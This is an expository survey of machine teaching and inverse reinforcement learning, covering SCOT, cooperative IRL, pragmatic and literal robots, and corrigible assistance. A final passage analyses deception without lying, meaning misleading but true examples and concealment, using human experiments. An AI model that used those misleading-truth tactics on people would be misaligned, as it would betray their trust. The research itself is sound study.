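Brown and Niekum give the example of a grid with two rows of three cells. The top left cell is the exit, the top middle cell is grey, and all the others, including the exit, are white. Each visit to a white cell earns w₀ and each visit to the grey cell earns w₁. The discount factor is 0.9. From the top right, someone can reach the exit in two steps through the grey cell, or in four by going around it along the bottom row. After discounting, the long route is worth 4.095w₀ and the short one 1.81w₀ + 0.9w₁. If the demonstrator takes the long route, then

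4.095w₀ ≥ 1.81w₀ + 0.9w₁, which simplifies to w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀

So if a white cell costs one point, the grey cell must cost at least 2.539.

Every choice yields inequalities like this. If the demonstrator takes action a in state s when b was also available, the weights w must satisfy

w · (μ(s, a) − μ(s, b)) ≥ 0

Here μ(s, a) lists the discounted count of each feature when someone takes action a in state s and then follows the demonstrated policy. On a graph of w₀ against w₁, the inequality rules out all weights on one side of a line through the origin, leaving a region called a half-space. Ng and Russell showed in 2000 that a policy is optimal for exactly those weights that satisfy the inequalities from all its choices.

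Multiplying both weights by the same positive number changes no decision, so only their direction from the origin matters. You can therefore measure the learner's uncertainty in degrees, starting from 360:

| Demonstration | What it implies | Directions left |
|---|---|---|
| From the bottom left, up to the exit | w₀ ≤ 0 | 180° |
| From the bottom middle, left and then up | w₁ ≤ w₀ ≤ 0 | 45° |
| From the top right, around the grey cell | w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ | 21.5° |

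The first demonstrator leaves at once instead of collecting more white cells, so white cells can't be worth having. The second avoids the grey cell when doing so adds no steps. A learner that sees only these two demonstrations might settle on −1 for white and −1.5 for grey, and would then cut through the grey cell from the top right. If the true weights are −1 and −4, that route loses 5.41 points instead of 4.10. The third demonstration prevents this mistake and also implies everything the other two imply, so a teacher who gives it can leave them out.

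Brown and Niekum state that any weights in the final region, except those that give every state the same reward, will lead the learner to do as well as the teacher. This fails at the region's edge, where weights of 0 for white and −1 for grey satisfy both inequalities but give the learner no reason ever to leave the grid. Weights strictly inside the region avoid this problem.

### Covering the constraints

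The people whose deliberate showing helped Ho and colleagues' IRL algorithm chose their routes by intuition. Brown and Niekum's algorithm, Set Cover Optimal Teaching (SCOT), calculates them:

1. Work out the optimal policy for the teacher's reward function, and the discounted feature counts μ for every state and action.
2. Write down the inequality for every alternative that the policy rejects.
3. Drop every inequality that the others already imply, using linear programming.
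4. Generate trajectories that follow the policy from each possible starting state, and note which of the remaining inequalities each one conveys.
5. Pick the trajectory that conveys the most inequalities not yet covered, and repeat until none is left.

In the six-cell grid, each of the five cells other than the exit has three actions that the policy doesn't take. These give 15 inequalities, of which only w₀ ≤ 0 and w₁ ≤ 2.539w₀ remain after the third step. The trajectory from the top right conveys both, so the algorithm stops after one demonstration, without ever having to run the learner.

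The last step does not always find the smallest set of trajectories. For example, if six inequalities remain, one trajectory might convey numbers 1 to 3, another 4 to 6, and a third 2 to 5. SCOT picks the third first because it conveys the most, and then needs the other two as well, though those two alone would have been enough. Brown and Niekum claim a guarantee with a factor of 1 − 1/e, or about 63%, but that factor applies to covering as much as possible with a fixed number of trajectories. For covering everything, the standard guarantee gets weaker as the number of inequalities grows. With 20 inequalities, it only limits the set to 3.6 times the minimum size.

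An earlier method (Cakmak and Lopes, 2012) repeatedly adds the demonstration that most reduces the volume of weights still possible. It estimates this volume by sampling random points and counting how many satisfy the inequalities. The method fails when two actions are equally good in some state and the teacher demonstrates both. The two inequalities then force an exact equality. With two features, this leaves only a line of possible weights. A line has no area, so the method stops even if the learner could still rule out more weights.

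Brown and Niekum compared the methods on 20 random grids of 81 cells with eight features. Each demonstration was a single action in a single cell:

| How the teacher chose | Actions shown | Reward lost | Cells with a wrong action | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Cakmak and Lopes, 10 million points | 8.5 | 0.555 | 18.6% | 10,291 s |
| At random | 17.7 | 0.015 | 10.1% | 0 s |
| SCOT without step 3 | 66.7 | 0.001 | 0.6% | 12.4 s |
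| SCOT | 17.2 | 0.001 | 0.7% | 0.97 s |

SCOT was about 10,000 times faster than the earlier method, which used half as many demonstrations but failed to teach the task. Brown and Niekum tested their own version of that method, which stops when no demonstration reduces the volume further. The original stops when the volume falls below a threshold that the user sets. The random teacher was a stronger baseline. With about as many demonstrations as SCOT, it left the learner with wrong actions in a tenth of the cells, but most of these mistakes must have been minor, because the learner lost very little reward.

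SCOT also provides a benchmark for active learning, in which the learner picks a state and asks what to do there. A learner that doesn't know the answers should need at least as many demonstrations as a teacher who does. On 100 random grids, Brown and Niekum compared SCOT's sequence with three ways of choosing questions. Asking about the state where the learner was least sure of the right action ended up no better than asking at random. Asking where the learner might lose the most reward by following its current best guess worked best, and came close to SCOT. The benchmark is approximate because SCOT can use more demonstrations than necessary.

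### When one environment is not enough

SCOT teaches a learner how to behave in one environment, but the reward function the learner infers there may fail in others. In the six-cell grid, weights of −1 and −20 produce the same behaviour as the true −1 and −4, so the learner can't tell them apart however many demonstrations it sees in that grid. Suppose that in another grid, going around the grey cell takes twelve steps instead of four. The teacher would cut through the grey cell, but a learner that had settled on −20 would still go around.

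*Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (Larian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) studies other kinds of feedback that can narrow the weights further. A teacher can compare two routes even if both are bad. In the first grid, it could say that cutting through the grey cell from the top right is better than wandering through eight white cells, counting the start and the exit. That comparison implies w₁ ≥ 4.32w₀, so the learner can now infer that grey is between 2.54 and 4.32 times as bad as white. The optimal policy never chooses between these two routes, so no demonstration could have revealed which is better.

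However, each comparison gives only one inequality, while a demonstration gives several. In one of the grids Larian and colleagues examined, five demonstrations narrowed the weights more than five comparisons did, but with unlimited feedback, comparisons narrowed them more. They also prove that even unlimited feedback of every kind can leave the reward function ambiguous if the teacher stays in one environment. For instance, a learner can't learn the weight for grey cells from a grid that has none.

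Their own algorithm first picks a few environments that together can convey all the inequalities, then picks feedback within them. In simulations, learners taught this way lost almost no reward in layouts they had never seen. Learners that received the same amount of feedback from randomly chosen environments lost more.

### A learner that sees different features

All these teachers assume that the learner can see every feature the reward depends on. A driving instructor may care about how nervous a pedestrian looks, while a self-driving car only measures the distance to the pedestrian. In Haug, Tschiatschek and Singla (2018), *Teaching Inverse Reinforcement Learners via Features and Demonstrations*, a matrix A describes what the learner sees. If a state has features φ, the learner sees Aφ, which may leave some of them out. The teaching risk is

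ρ = max ⟨w*, v⟩ over all v with Av = 0 and ‖v‖ ≤ 1

The vector w* holds the true weights, scaled to length 1, and each v is a difference in feature counts that the learner can't see. The risk is 0 if nothing hidden affects the reward, and 1 if only hidden things do. If the learner copies the teacher perfectly as far as it can see, the gap between their true rewards is at most ρ times the distance between their full feature counts.

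Haug and colleagues illustrate the problem with a corridor of five cells, worth −1, −0.5, 0, 0.5 and 1 from left to right. The learner can recognise only the middle cell and is equally likely to start in any cell. The best policy is to go right and then move back and forth between the last two cells, which earns 0.75 per step in the long run. A learner that does the same at the left end passes through the middle cell just as often, so it thinks it has copied the teacher, but it earns −0.75. The teacher can limit the damage by demonstrating a worse policy, moving back and forth between the middle cell and the one to its right. This earns only 0.25 per step, but the learner's worst misreading of it earns −0.25 instead of −0.75.

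A better remedy is to let the learner see more. This could mean adding a sensor to a robot or giving a person a hint about what to watch. The teacher in the paper has a list of features it can teach and picks the one that reduces the risk most. In the corridor, the risk starts at 1, and teaching the learner to recognise the right-hand cell lowers it only to 0.77. Yet a learner that can count visits to that cell can no longer go left by mistake, because only the best policy visits it as often as possible. The risk is a bound on the worst possible outcome and can greatly overstate how bad the likely outcome is, as Haug and colleagues also found in their simulations.

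In 100 random grids, learners did better when the teacher chose features by teaching risk than when it chose them at random. They did slightly better with a teacher that simulated the learner's response to every candidate feature, but this simulation took far longer and required knowing how the learner learns. A teacher that uses teaching risk needs to know only what the learner can't see, though even that may be hard to find out.

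### Following the learner's progress

SCOT chooses all its demonstrations in advance, which suits a learner that applies every inequality at once and never forgets it. Many learners instead adjust their weights a little after each demonstration. Kamalaruban, Devidze and colleagues (2019), in *Interactive Teaching Algorithms for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, study one whose weights λ change by the rule

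λ′ = λ + η (μ_demo − μ_learner)

The two μ terms are the discounted feature counts of the demonstration and of the learner's current policy, both from the same starting state, and η is the step size. If the learner still drives over grass and the demonstration avoids it, the update lowers the weight on grass.

A teacher who knows the rule and the current weights can pick the demonstration that brings the weights closest to a target. Kamalaruban and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations needed then grows only with the logarithm of the required accuracy. If each demonstration halved the remaining error, ten would reduce it about a thousandfold. The proof assumes that the teacher always has a demonstration that moves the weights in nearly the right direction, and that the learner's kind of reward function can represent the task.

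In a simple driving simulation, a teacher without this inside knowledge did almost as well. After every five demonstrations, it tested the learner and then showed the route on which the learner's expected reward differed most from the teacher's. This worked much better than random demonstrations until the learner faced a task it couldn't represent. Driving in the carpool lane earned one point, but lost five if police were present. The learner gave each feature a separate weight and added them up, so it couldn't learn that police mattered only in that lane. The teacher kept returning to this task because the difference in expected reward never went away, and the learner ended up worse overall than with random demonstrations. A learner with a more flexible reward function did not have this problem.

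Yengera, Devidze and colleagues (2021), in *Curriculum Design for Teaching via Demonstrations*, put the demonstrations in order using only the two policies. Their teacher always shows the trajectory ξ with the largest ratio

P(teacher's actions in ξ) / P(learner's actions in ξ)

where the numerator is the probability that the teacher's policy would choose all the actions in ξ, and the denominator is the same probability for the learner's current policy. If the teacher would take one route 80% of the time and the learner 40%, the ratio is 2. If the figures for another route are 50% and 5%, the ratio is 10, so the teacher shows that one first. For an IRL learner of the same type, Yengera and colleagues prove that the number of demonstrations again grows only logarithmically, although this teacher doesn't know the update rule. Their conditions include a linear reward function and predictable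 transitions.

In a similar driving simulation, this order taught faster than SCOT's demonstrations or a random order. The comparison is a little unfair to SCOT, which is designed to find the smallest set of demonstrations that a learner with perfect memory would need. Once that set ran out, the experimenters filled the remaining lessons with random demonstrations.

### People as teachers and as learners

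Machine teaching can also help people choose demonstrations. In *Training People to Reward Robots* (2025), researchers calculated near-optimal demonstrations for a practice skill and used them to guide novices who were teaching a robot. The robot's learning improved by 89% on the skill people had practised and by 70% on other skills. The improvement on other skills suggests that people learned something about how to demonstrate, beyond copying particular movements.

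The robot can also guide its teacher. In *Robots That Know What to Ask* (2026), a robot arm tells people which feature it is unsure about before asking them for demonstrations. This reverses Haug's feature teaching, since the learner tells the teacher what is missing.

A robot can also be the teacher, and a person the learner. *Teaching Robot Policies to Humans Using Erroneous Examples* (2026) treats people as IRL learners who infer a robot's reward weights from its demonstrations and then use them to predict what it will do. For example, a robot vacuum might take a longer path to stay away from furniture. One well-chosen run, like the route around the grey cell, would let a person infer that the vacuum's penalty for passing close to a chair is larger than its penalty for the extra distance. But the person can infer this only if they consider that the vacuum might be avoiding furniture. Otherwise,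 they may conclude that it is bad at finding short paths, and would learn more from being told to watch the chairs.

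## When the learner knows that it is being taught

The IRL learners described so far only watch, and they don't know that anyone is teaching them. A robot in someone's kitchen could do better by taking into account that its owner wants it to learn, and by helping with the cooking while it works out what she wants.

*Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues, 2016) describes this situation as a game in which a person and a robot act in the same environment, see each other's actions and receive the same payoff. The payoff depends on a parameter θ, such as which meal the person wants. Only the person knows θ, but both players know its prior. The robot aims to maximise the person's payoff. If it copied the person's reward function instead, a robot that watched people get coffee every morning might learn to want coffee for itself.

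### Why an expert is not the best teacher

In the paper's main example, a person can make two paperclips, two staples or one of each. A robot can then make 90 paperclips, 90 staples or 50 of each. A paperclip is worth θ and a staple 1 − θ, and the robot initially treats every θ between 0 and 1 as equally likely.

An expert who ignores the robot makes two staples if θ is below 1/2, two paperclips if it is above, and one of each only if it is exactly 1/2. A robot that expects this and sees two staples can infer only that θ is below 1/2. It does best by acting on the average of the remaining values, 1/4, so it makes 90 staples.

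Suppose θ is 0.49. The expert's two staples earn 1.02 and the robot's 90 earn 45.90, for a total of 46.92. If she makes one of each instead, she earns 1.00, and the robot concludes that θ is 1/2 and makes 50 of each, earning another 50. She loses 0.02 on her own items and gains 4.10 on the robot's. Making one of each always leads to a total of 51, while two paperclips lead to 92θ and two staples lead to 92(1 − θ), so she should make one of each whenever θ is between 41/92 and 51/92. When she does this, the robot has no reason to change its response, so the two policies are in equilibrium.

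The example proves that expert behaviour can be suboptimal, but the loss in this case is small. Averaged over all values of θ, the better policy raises the total from 69 to about 69.3, because few people value paperclips and staples almost equally.

### Planning for two players

The person's best action depends on what the robot will infer, which depends on how the robot thinks she chooses, and so on. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues avoid this regress by imagining a coordinator that instructs both players before the person learns θ. The coordinator tells the robot what to do and gives the person a rule for every possible θ, such as "add bread if you want a sandwich and tomatoes if you want soup". It then updates its belief about θ from what she adds. The coordinator's problem is a POMDP with θ as the hidden part of the state, and its best policy gives the best pair of policies for the two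 players. The players need to track only the state of the world and the robot's belief about θ.

The number of possible rules grows very quickly with the number of recipes. In the cooking task from *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Malik, Palaniappan and colleagues, 2018), each player can add bread, meat, tomatoes or nothing. With two recipes, the person has 16 possible rules, which combine with the robot's four actions to give 64 options per turn. With ten recipes, there would be more than four million options per turn.

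Malik and colleagues remove this growth by using the fact that the person knows θ. Once the planner has a candidate plan for how the robot would respond to each of her actions, it can calculate her best action for each recipe and ignore every other rule. The planner then has to choose only among the robot's four actions. The solution is still optimal, and exact methods ran several orders of magnitude faster in their tests. The planner can also handle a person who makes mistakes, if it has a model of how her choices depend on the value of each action.

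### Teaching as a means to an end

In optimal teaching, efficient learning is the objective. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues point out that in their game, efficient learning is a property of the best policies, in which the person teaches only because a better-informed robot earns more reward. Someone with θ = 0.9 has no reason to show the robot that θ is not 0.7, because the robot will make 90 paperclips either way. A teacher who wanted the robot's estimate to be accurate would care about the difference. The demonstrators in *Communication in Action* also gained something from the observer's belief itself, whereas a player in this game values the robot's beliefs only for their effect on what the robot does.

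A simulated navigation experiment illustrates the difference. A person steers a robot around a grid for half the available time, and the robot then continues alone. The reward in each cell is a weighted sum of 3 or 10 features, and the robot infers the weights using standard IRL. An expert demonstrator heads for the highest reward and stays there. The instructive demonstrator picks a path that earns reward and whose feature counts are close to those the robot would expect from the true weights. On a map with two good areas, the instructive demonstrator visits both.

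The researchers compared the two on 500 random reward functions for each number of features. They measured regret, which is how much less reward the robot earns than it would if it knew the true weights. Instructive demonstrations cut the average regret from 11.3 to 0.2 with 3 features, and from 16.1 to 4.3 with 10. With 10 features, however, the squared distance between the robot's estimate of the rewards and the truth fell only from 15.3 to 13.3, so the robot had learned enough to act well without learning the reward function well. The robot still treated the demonstrations as an expert's, so all of the improvement came from the demonstrator.

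### A robot that expects teaching

Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, let both players adapt. A pedagogic person takes into account what the robot will infer from her actions. A pragmatic robot knows this and interprets her actions accordingly, which makes it a trusting learner. The person chooses action a_H with probability

π(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) ∝ exp(β Q(s, b, a_H, a_R; θ))

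and the robot updates its belief b by

b′(θ) ∝ π(a_H | s, b, a_R; θ) b(θ)

Here s is the state, a_R is the robot's action, which the person sees before choosing hers, and Q is the payoff the pair can expect from then on. A larger β means she picks the better action more reliably. As in Bayesian pedagogy, the two equations depend on each other, but here the person tries to increase the payoff rather than the robot's belief in the truth. In a pragmatic-pedagogic equilibrium, both equations hold and the robot takes the action with the highest expected Q.

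In one of the paper's cooking examples, the person wants soup but the robot thinks she wants salad. Only the salad needs spinach. On her second turn, the person waits. A literal robot, which is a naive learner, assumes that she is acting as if it already knew the recipe, so it doesn't realise that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added spinach to make that clear. As a made-up example, suppose the robot's prior for soup is 20%. If it thinks that waiting is equally likely for either dish, its belief in soup stays at 20%. If it expects someone who wants soup to wait 90% of the time and someone who wants salad to wait 10% of the time, its belief in soup rises to 69%.

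Fisac and colleagues found that, with four recipes and β = 5, the pair at equilibrium cooked the right dish 97% of the time, compared with 46% for an expert and a literal robot. When the person chose more erratically, at β = 1, the figures fell to 29% and 24%. These comparisons change both players at once, so they don't measure how much the robot's interpretation contributed. The simulated person also behaves exactly as the pragmatic robot's model predicts, which a real person might not.

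Fisac and colleagues also acknowledge that there may be several equilibria, as with the demonstrator who could press A with either hand. If someone presses a blue button to ask for a blue object but the robot takes blue to mean red, they will get the wrong object every time. People often settle on whichever option stands out, and Fisac and colleagues leave building this tendency into robots for later work.

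### When one round is enough

Finding an equilibrium over many turns is usually too slow for a robot at work. In July 2026, Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, identified a class of games in which a short chain of reasoning is enough. The chain has four players:

- The solipsistic expert acts as if she were alone.
- The naive robot assumes that the person is a solipsistic expert, as in standard IRL.
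- The pedagogic person takes into account how the naive robot will respond.
- The pragmatic robot assumes that the person is pedagogic.

In their example, the person and the robot have stacked two blocks and will each add one more, with the person going first. A low shape needs both new blocks at the side, while a tall shape needs one at the side and one on top. Each correct block earns a point, and each wrong one loses a point.

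A solipsistic expert who wants the low shape puts her block at the side. One who wants the tall shape has no preference, so she puts it at the side half the time. Suppose the robot starts with a probability of 20% for the low shape. If the person puts her block at the side, the naive robot's belief in the low shape rises only to

0.2 × 1 / (0.2 × 1 + 0.8 × 1/2) = 1/3

so it puts its own block on top and completes the tall shape. If she had put hers on top, the robot would have been certain that she wanted the tall shape. Someone who wants the low shape therefore has no way to get it. Lazarski and Fisac call this limit on the robot's belief an inference ceiling. They call the robot incorrigible here because the person cannot correct it. The same thing happens whenever the prior for the low shape is below 1/3.

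The pedagogic person breaks the tie because she knows that the naive robot sometimes makes mistakes, and makes fewer when it is more certain. If she wants the tall shape, she does better to put her block on top, which earns her team an average of 1.76 points with one setting of the robot's error rate, compared with 1.32 from the side. If she wants the low shape, her team can expect 0.68 points from the side and −0.24 from the top. Each shape now has its own best move, so the pragmatic robot can infer from a block at the side that she wants the low shape, whatever its prior.

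Lazarski and Fisac call a game action-separable if it meets two conditions. The pedagogic person's best actions for one goal must not be best for any other, and choosing them must not reduce the team's reward below what it could get if the robot knew the goal. The pedagogic person and the pragmatic robot then get as much reward as a fully informed team. No other pair of policies can do better, so they are already at an equilibrium, and more rounds of reasoning would not help. An algorithm can check the conditions and find the policies about as quickly as it could plan for a known goal.

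The paperclip game meets neither condition. Someone with θ = 0.49 gives up 0.02 to send her signal, and three actions cannot distinguish infinitely many values of θ.

The evidence is the proof and calculations for the block example, and no human participants were tested. The proof also applies to the limit in which both players are perfectly rational, and real people may be far from it. At β = 2, the person is about seven times as likely to choose an action as one worth a point less. By the paper's formulas, a block at the side then raises the pragmatic robot's belief in the low shape from 20% to only 42%, so the robot still builds the tall one. At β = 5, the belief reaches 71%.

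### When the person is not teaching

A robot may not know whether a person is teaching it or just getting on with the task. Milli and Dragan (2019), in *Literal or Pedagogic Human?*, ask which wrong assumption does more harm. In the block example, with a prior of 20% for the low shape and no accidental errors, each pair builds the right shape this often:

| Robot | Person | Right shape |
|---|---|---|
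| Pragmatic | Pedagogic | 100% |
| Literal | Pedagogic | 80% |
| Literal | Literal | 80% |
| Pragmatic | Literal | 60% |

The literal person is the solipsistic expert, and the literal robot is the naive one. The literal robot always builds the tall shape, so it is right 80% of the time. The pragmatic robot takes every block at the side to mean the low shape, but a literal person who wants the tall shape puts her block there half the time.

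Milli and Dragan prove that the four pairs come in this order, apart from ties, in every game with a shared payoff. The argument takes three steps:

1. The pragmatic robot's policy is the best response to a pedagogic person. With her, it does at least as well as the literal robot.
2. The pedagogic person chooses her actions to help the literal robot. With that robot, she does at least as well as a literal person.
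3. The literal robot's policy is the best response to a literal person. With her, it does at least as well as the pragmatic robot.

A literal robot with a pedagogic person therefore does at least as well as a pragmatic robot with a literal person. The person does not have to be perfectly rational, but the second step requires that her teaching not make things worse. Her teaching could make things worse if, for example, she lingered on a safe orange tile and the robot inferred that she liked orange.

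The theorem doesn't settle which robot to build, because a designer can choose the robot but not the person. In the block example, the literal robot succeeds 80% of the time with either kind of person. The pragmatic robot succeeds 60% of the time if nobody teaches and 100% if everybody does, so it is the better choice if more than half of people teach.

Milli and Dragan tested the two robots on the coloured-tile demonstrations that Ho and colleagues had collected from 60 people, some of whom were trying to teach another person. Each robot had to pick the correct reward function out of eight. As the theorem predicts, the pragmatic robot did significantly worse with people who were just doing the task than the literal robot did with people who were teaching. More surprisingly, the literal robot was slightly more accurate than the pragmatic robot with people who were teaching, though the difference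 was not significant. In simulations where the teacher behaved exactly as the model assumes, the pragmatic robot was better.

Part of the explanation may be that not everyone in the teaching group taught. The literal model described 30% of the group better than the pedagogic model did. When Milli and Dragan simulated that mixture, the pragmatic robot's accuracy fell to 90%, while the literal robot's hardly changed. But the pragmatic robot would still have been more accurate than the literal one, so people must also differ from the model in other ways that reduce the pragmatic robot's accuracy more.

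Giving the pragmatic robot a model that allowed for a mixture of literal and pedagogic behaviour did not help, even though this model predicted people's actions much better. Milli and Dragan show with a small example how better predictions can lead to worse inferences. Suppose that people with one goal choose action A twice and B once, and people with another goal choose B twice and C four times. An accurate model of these choices gives B a probability of 1/3 under either goal, so seeing B tells the robot nothing. A second model gets the second goal backwards, with B twice as likely as C. It predicts the data less well, but it treats B as evidence for the second goal, which is right in two cases out of three. Its mistake about C does no harm, since only people with the second goal ever choose C. If the goals start out equally likely, the second model gives the full list of true goals a probability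 of 4/27, compared with 1/8 for the accurate one. (The paper prints 8/81 instead of 4/27, which would reverse the result, but its own data give 4/27.)

### Which assumption to build in

The experimental evidence favours the literal robot, but it comes from one task and 60 people, none of whom thought they were teaching a robot. Milli and Dragan suggest making robots easier to teach instead of programming them to treat people's behaviour as teaching. People might find it easier to learn how a simple robot interprets them than to behave in the way a more sophisticated robot is designed for. This fits the prediction by Hadfield-Menell and colleagues that experienced users will choose demonstrations that help the robot learn quickly, even if they do the task somewhat less well.

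Lazarski and Fisac, replying to Milli and Dragan, argue that a pragmatic robot gives people more control because it responds more to what they do, even if its model of them is wrong. The block example supports this only for people who know what their moves mean to the robot and so can get either shape. Someone who doesn't know might ask for the low shape by accident.

A pragmatic robot is therefore a better choice when the same person will use it repeatedly, can see what it does and can learn its conventions. If it has to learn from strangers, or from recordings of people who did not know a robot would watch them, the literal assumption is safer. But a literal robot can have limits that practice cannot overcome. In the block example, a person who wants the low shape can understand the robot perfectly and still have no move that gets it built.

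## Misleading a learner with true examples

The person and the robot in these games share a payoff, so the robot never has to consider whether she is hiding something when she leaves it out. A customer does have to consider this when watching the salesman with the rival product. The salesman's toy has two functions, and he shows only function A, which works exactly as he shows it.

### How much suspicion helps

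With even priors, a naive learner who sees only A assigns a probability of 1/3 to there being two functions. A trusting learner is more sophisticated but ends up further from the truth, assigning only 1/5 after one round of reasoning.

Suppose instead that the learner thinks the sender is helpful with probability p and otherwise bent on hiding B. If the toy has two functions, a helpful sender shows A alone with probability 1/4 and a hider always does, which gives p/4 + (1 − p), or 1 − 0.75p. If the toy has one function, either kind of sender can only show A. Bayes' theorem then gives

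P(two functions, given A alone) = (1 − 0.75p) / (2 − 0.75p)

The learner's belief is 0.2 when p = 1, about 0.385 when p = 0.5, and 0.5 when p = 0. At p = 2/3 it is 1/3, the same as the naive learner's. A learner who trusts this salesman more, with p above 2/3, would do better to ignore the fact that someone chose the demonstration.

Full suspicion only returns the learner to its prior about B, because a teacher who wanted to hide any second function would show A alone whether or not B existed. (A sender's silence can be evidence of B if he could have proved that there was no B, but nobody can prove that by demonstrating A.) Full suspicion also keeps the learner from learning from an honest teacher. When an honest teacher demonstrates a toy that has only one function, a trusting learner gives the truth a probability of 4/5, while a fully suspicious one stays at 1/2.

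The formula applies equally to ignorance and bad faith, because a well-meaning sender who knows only about A will also show A alone every time. The learner should therefore discount the omission just as much in either case. An omission misleads more when helpful teachers rarely leave B out. At p = 0.9, the learner ends up with a 25% belief in two functions, but this would drop to 9% if helpful teachers never left B out.

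### Misleading or merely unhelpful

The salesman has only two things to show. Someone with more options can also give a true answer that is of no use. Ransom, Voorspoels and colleagues (2017), in *A cognitive analysis of deception without lying*, model this choice with a receiver who is unsure what kind of sender it faces:

P_receiver(h | x) ∝ Σ P_sender(x | h, s) P(h) P(s)

Here x is the message, and the sum is over kinds of sender, s. Every sender follows the teacher's rule from Bayesian pedagogy. Each kind combines an aim, given by α, with an assumption about how the receiver will react. A helpful sender has α = 1, a careless one α = 0 and a concealing one α = −1.

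This concealer is milder than one who always hides B. With a naive learner, he weights each demonstration by the reciprocal of the learner's resulting belief in the truth. Showing A alone gets a weight of 3 and showing both functions gets a weight of 1, so he hides B three times in four. After seeing only A, a learner certain of facing this concealer would assign a probability of 3/7 to there being two functions, slightly below its prior.

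The receiver infers both the truth and the sender's aim from the same message, which a sender can exploit. A hint that seems to point clearly to one answer looks carefully chosen. If the receiver thinks the sender is either helpful or careless, such a hint is evidence that the sender is helpful, which makes the receiver more confident in the answer. A useless hint doesn't make the sender seem helpful. But a hint that looks informative usually contains some real information, which a suspicious receiver can use.

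In a preliminary study, Ransom and colleagues asked 96 psychology students to choose replies in seven imagined situations. In one, a man with a history of gambling problems comes home from Las Vegas having won $2,000 at poker and lost $4,500 on other games, and his wife asks whether he gambled. The students could pick the full truth, one of two lies, one of two uninformative remarks, or one of two misleading truths such as "I won $2000 playing Poker". They chose the full truth 37% of the time, a misleading truth 37%, an uninformative remark 15%, and a lie 10%.

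The next study used a game in which a pirate gives an explorer a hint about which of four treasure maps is genuine. Both know the pirate can't lie, so every spot he marks must contain treasure. A helpful hint excludes all three false maps, and an uninformative one fits all four. A misleading hint resembles one of the false maps, but may also exclude one or two of the four.

A rough calculation shows when misleading is worthwhile. Suppose that the explorer trusts the hint with probability t and then picks the false map it resembles, and otherwise picks at random from the maps still possible. If the misleading hint excludes k of the four maps, the explorer picks the genuine one with probability (1 − t)/(4 − k), compared with 1/4 after an uninformative hint. The pirate should therefore mislead if t is greater than k/4. Any trust at all is enough if the hint excludes no maps, but t must be greater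 than 1/2 if it excludes two.

The 120 students who played the pirate chose the misleading hint less often when it excluded more maps (p < .001), and overall they preferred the uninformative hint. The experimenters varied the explorer's suspicion by telling students that between one and five of the six sailors who might have sent the hint were deceivers, and that the explorer knew how many. By the calculation above, if the explorer's trust matches the share of honest sailors, a pirate should always mislead when there is one deceiver and should stop using hints that exclude any map when there are five. The students' choices barely differed with the number of deceivers, and the difference was not statistically significant (p = .11). The test treated all 3,600 choices as independent although they came from 120 people, which normally makes an effect easier to find.

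Ransom and colleagues suspected that the crew numbers were too hard to keep in mind, so in their last study they told players directly whether the explorer thought the hint came from a teammate or an opponent. They recruited 98 adults online and analysed 76, after excluding people who seemed to have misunderstood the game. Players misled much more often when the explorer expected a teammate (p < .001), though the uninformative hint was still the most popular overall. People apparently adjust to a receiver's suspicion, but only when it is obvious.

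None of the three studies had a real receiver, so they show which tactics people choose but not how well the tactics work. Navarro, Ransom and colleagues (2019) returned to the subject in *Where the truth lies*. *Designing and detecting lies by reasoning about other agents* (Oey, Schachner and Vul, 2022) reports that, in this line of work, senders generally prefer misleading to lying but switch to uninformative answers when receivers are suspicious.

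Oey and colleagues also point out that opponents who reason about each other may never settle on a strategy. An explorer who expects to be misled avoids the map that the hint resembles. A pirate who foresees this can hint at the genuine map, and an explorer who foresees that should follow the hint. Oey and colleagues deal with this by assuming that people reason a limited number of steps and expect their opponents to do the same.

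### Real senders and real receivers

Two papers from 2011 describe games in which both the informant and the learner are people. Warner and colleagues, who model a misleader as a teacher with a negative α, had 64 students play in pairs with pictures of boats. Each boat spanned one, two or three neighbouring windows out of three. The informant covered one window, and the learner guessed whether there was boat or water behind it. In half the pairs, both players scored when the learner was right, and in the others the informant scored only when the learner was wrong. The learners knew which game they were playing.

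When the boat filled all three windows, helpful informants left both ends visible 98% of the time, which ruled out every other boat. Misleading informants covered an end 99% of the time, so the boat could be the largest or a medium one. An informant can leave exactly two possibilities open for any of the six boats. Learners were right 87% of the time with helpful informants and 51% with misleading ones. Because they knew about the deception, learners with misleading informants could only guess between the two possibilities, as the toy formula predicts for full suspicion.

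Learners' guesses about the same picture also depended, as predicted, on whether a helpful or a misleading informant had chosen it (p < .01). If boat is visible in the middle and at one end, a learner with a helpful informant should guess water behind the last window, because a helpful informant would have shown both ends of a large boat. A learner with a misleading informant has more reason to guess boat.

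In a second experiment, Warner and colleagues did not tell learners what the informant wanted. Many learners worked this out. After 48 rounds, learners rated helpful informants at 3.9 and misleading ones at −2.5 on a scale from −10 to 10. They were 80% accurate with helpful informants and 46% accurate with misleading ones. The analysis leaves out about a third of the pairs, mostly because the learner had made mistakes even when only one answer was possible, so it covers the more attentive players. Learners could apparently also see their own scores, which showed them how often they had been wrong, whereas the salesman's customer gets no such feedback unless she happens to find B.

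In *To catch a liar*, Montague, Navarro and colleagues (2011) also allowed lying. An informant knew where a rectangle was on a board and could mark points as inside or outside it, truthfully or falsely. The learner had five moves per board and could use each one to ask for a hint or to dig, which revealed the truth about one spot. The 116 students played in pairs. The informant was supposed to help the learner in half of the pairs and deceive the learner in the other half.

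Deceivers lied in 41% of their hints. Another 31% were true but of little use, because they marked points far outside the rectangle. Learners who received more lies drew less accurate rectangles (r = 0.40). The correlation for distant true points was weaker and not significant (r = 0.23, p = .10). The best predictor of accuracy was how many of the hints marked inside corners of the rectangle, which are the most helpful points to show. Much of the harm may therefore have come from deceivers leaving out these corners.

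Learners rated deceivers as much less helpful than helpers, but they didn't check deceivers' hints much more often. They verified 29% of the deceivers' hints and 28% of the helpers' by digging at the same spot. More than a third of learners never checked a hint. Each check used one of five moves, and it would not have exposed a true hint that was chosen because it was useless.

### Children and the missing functions

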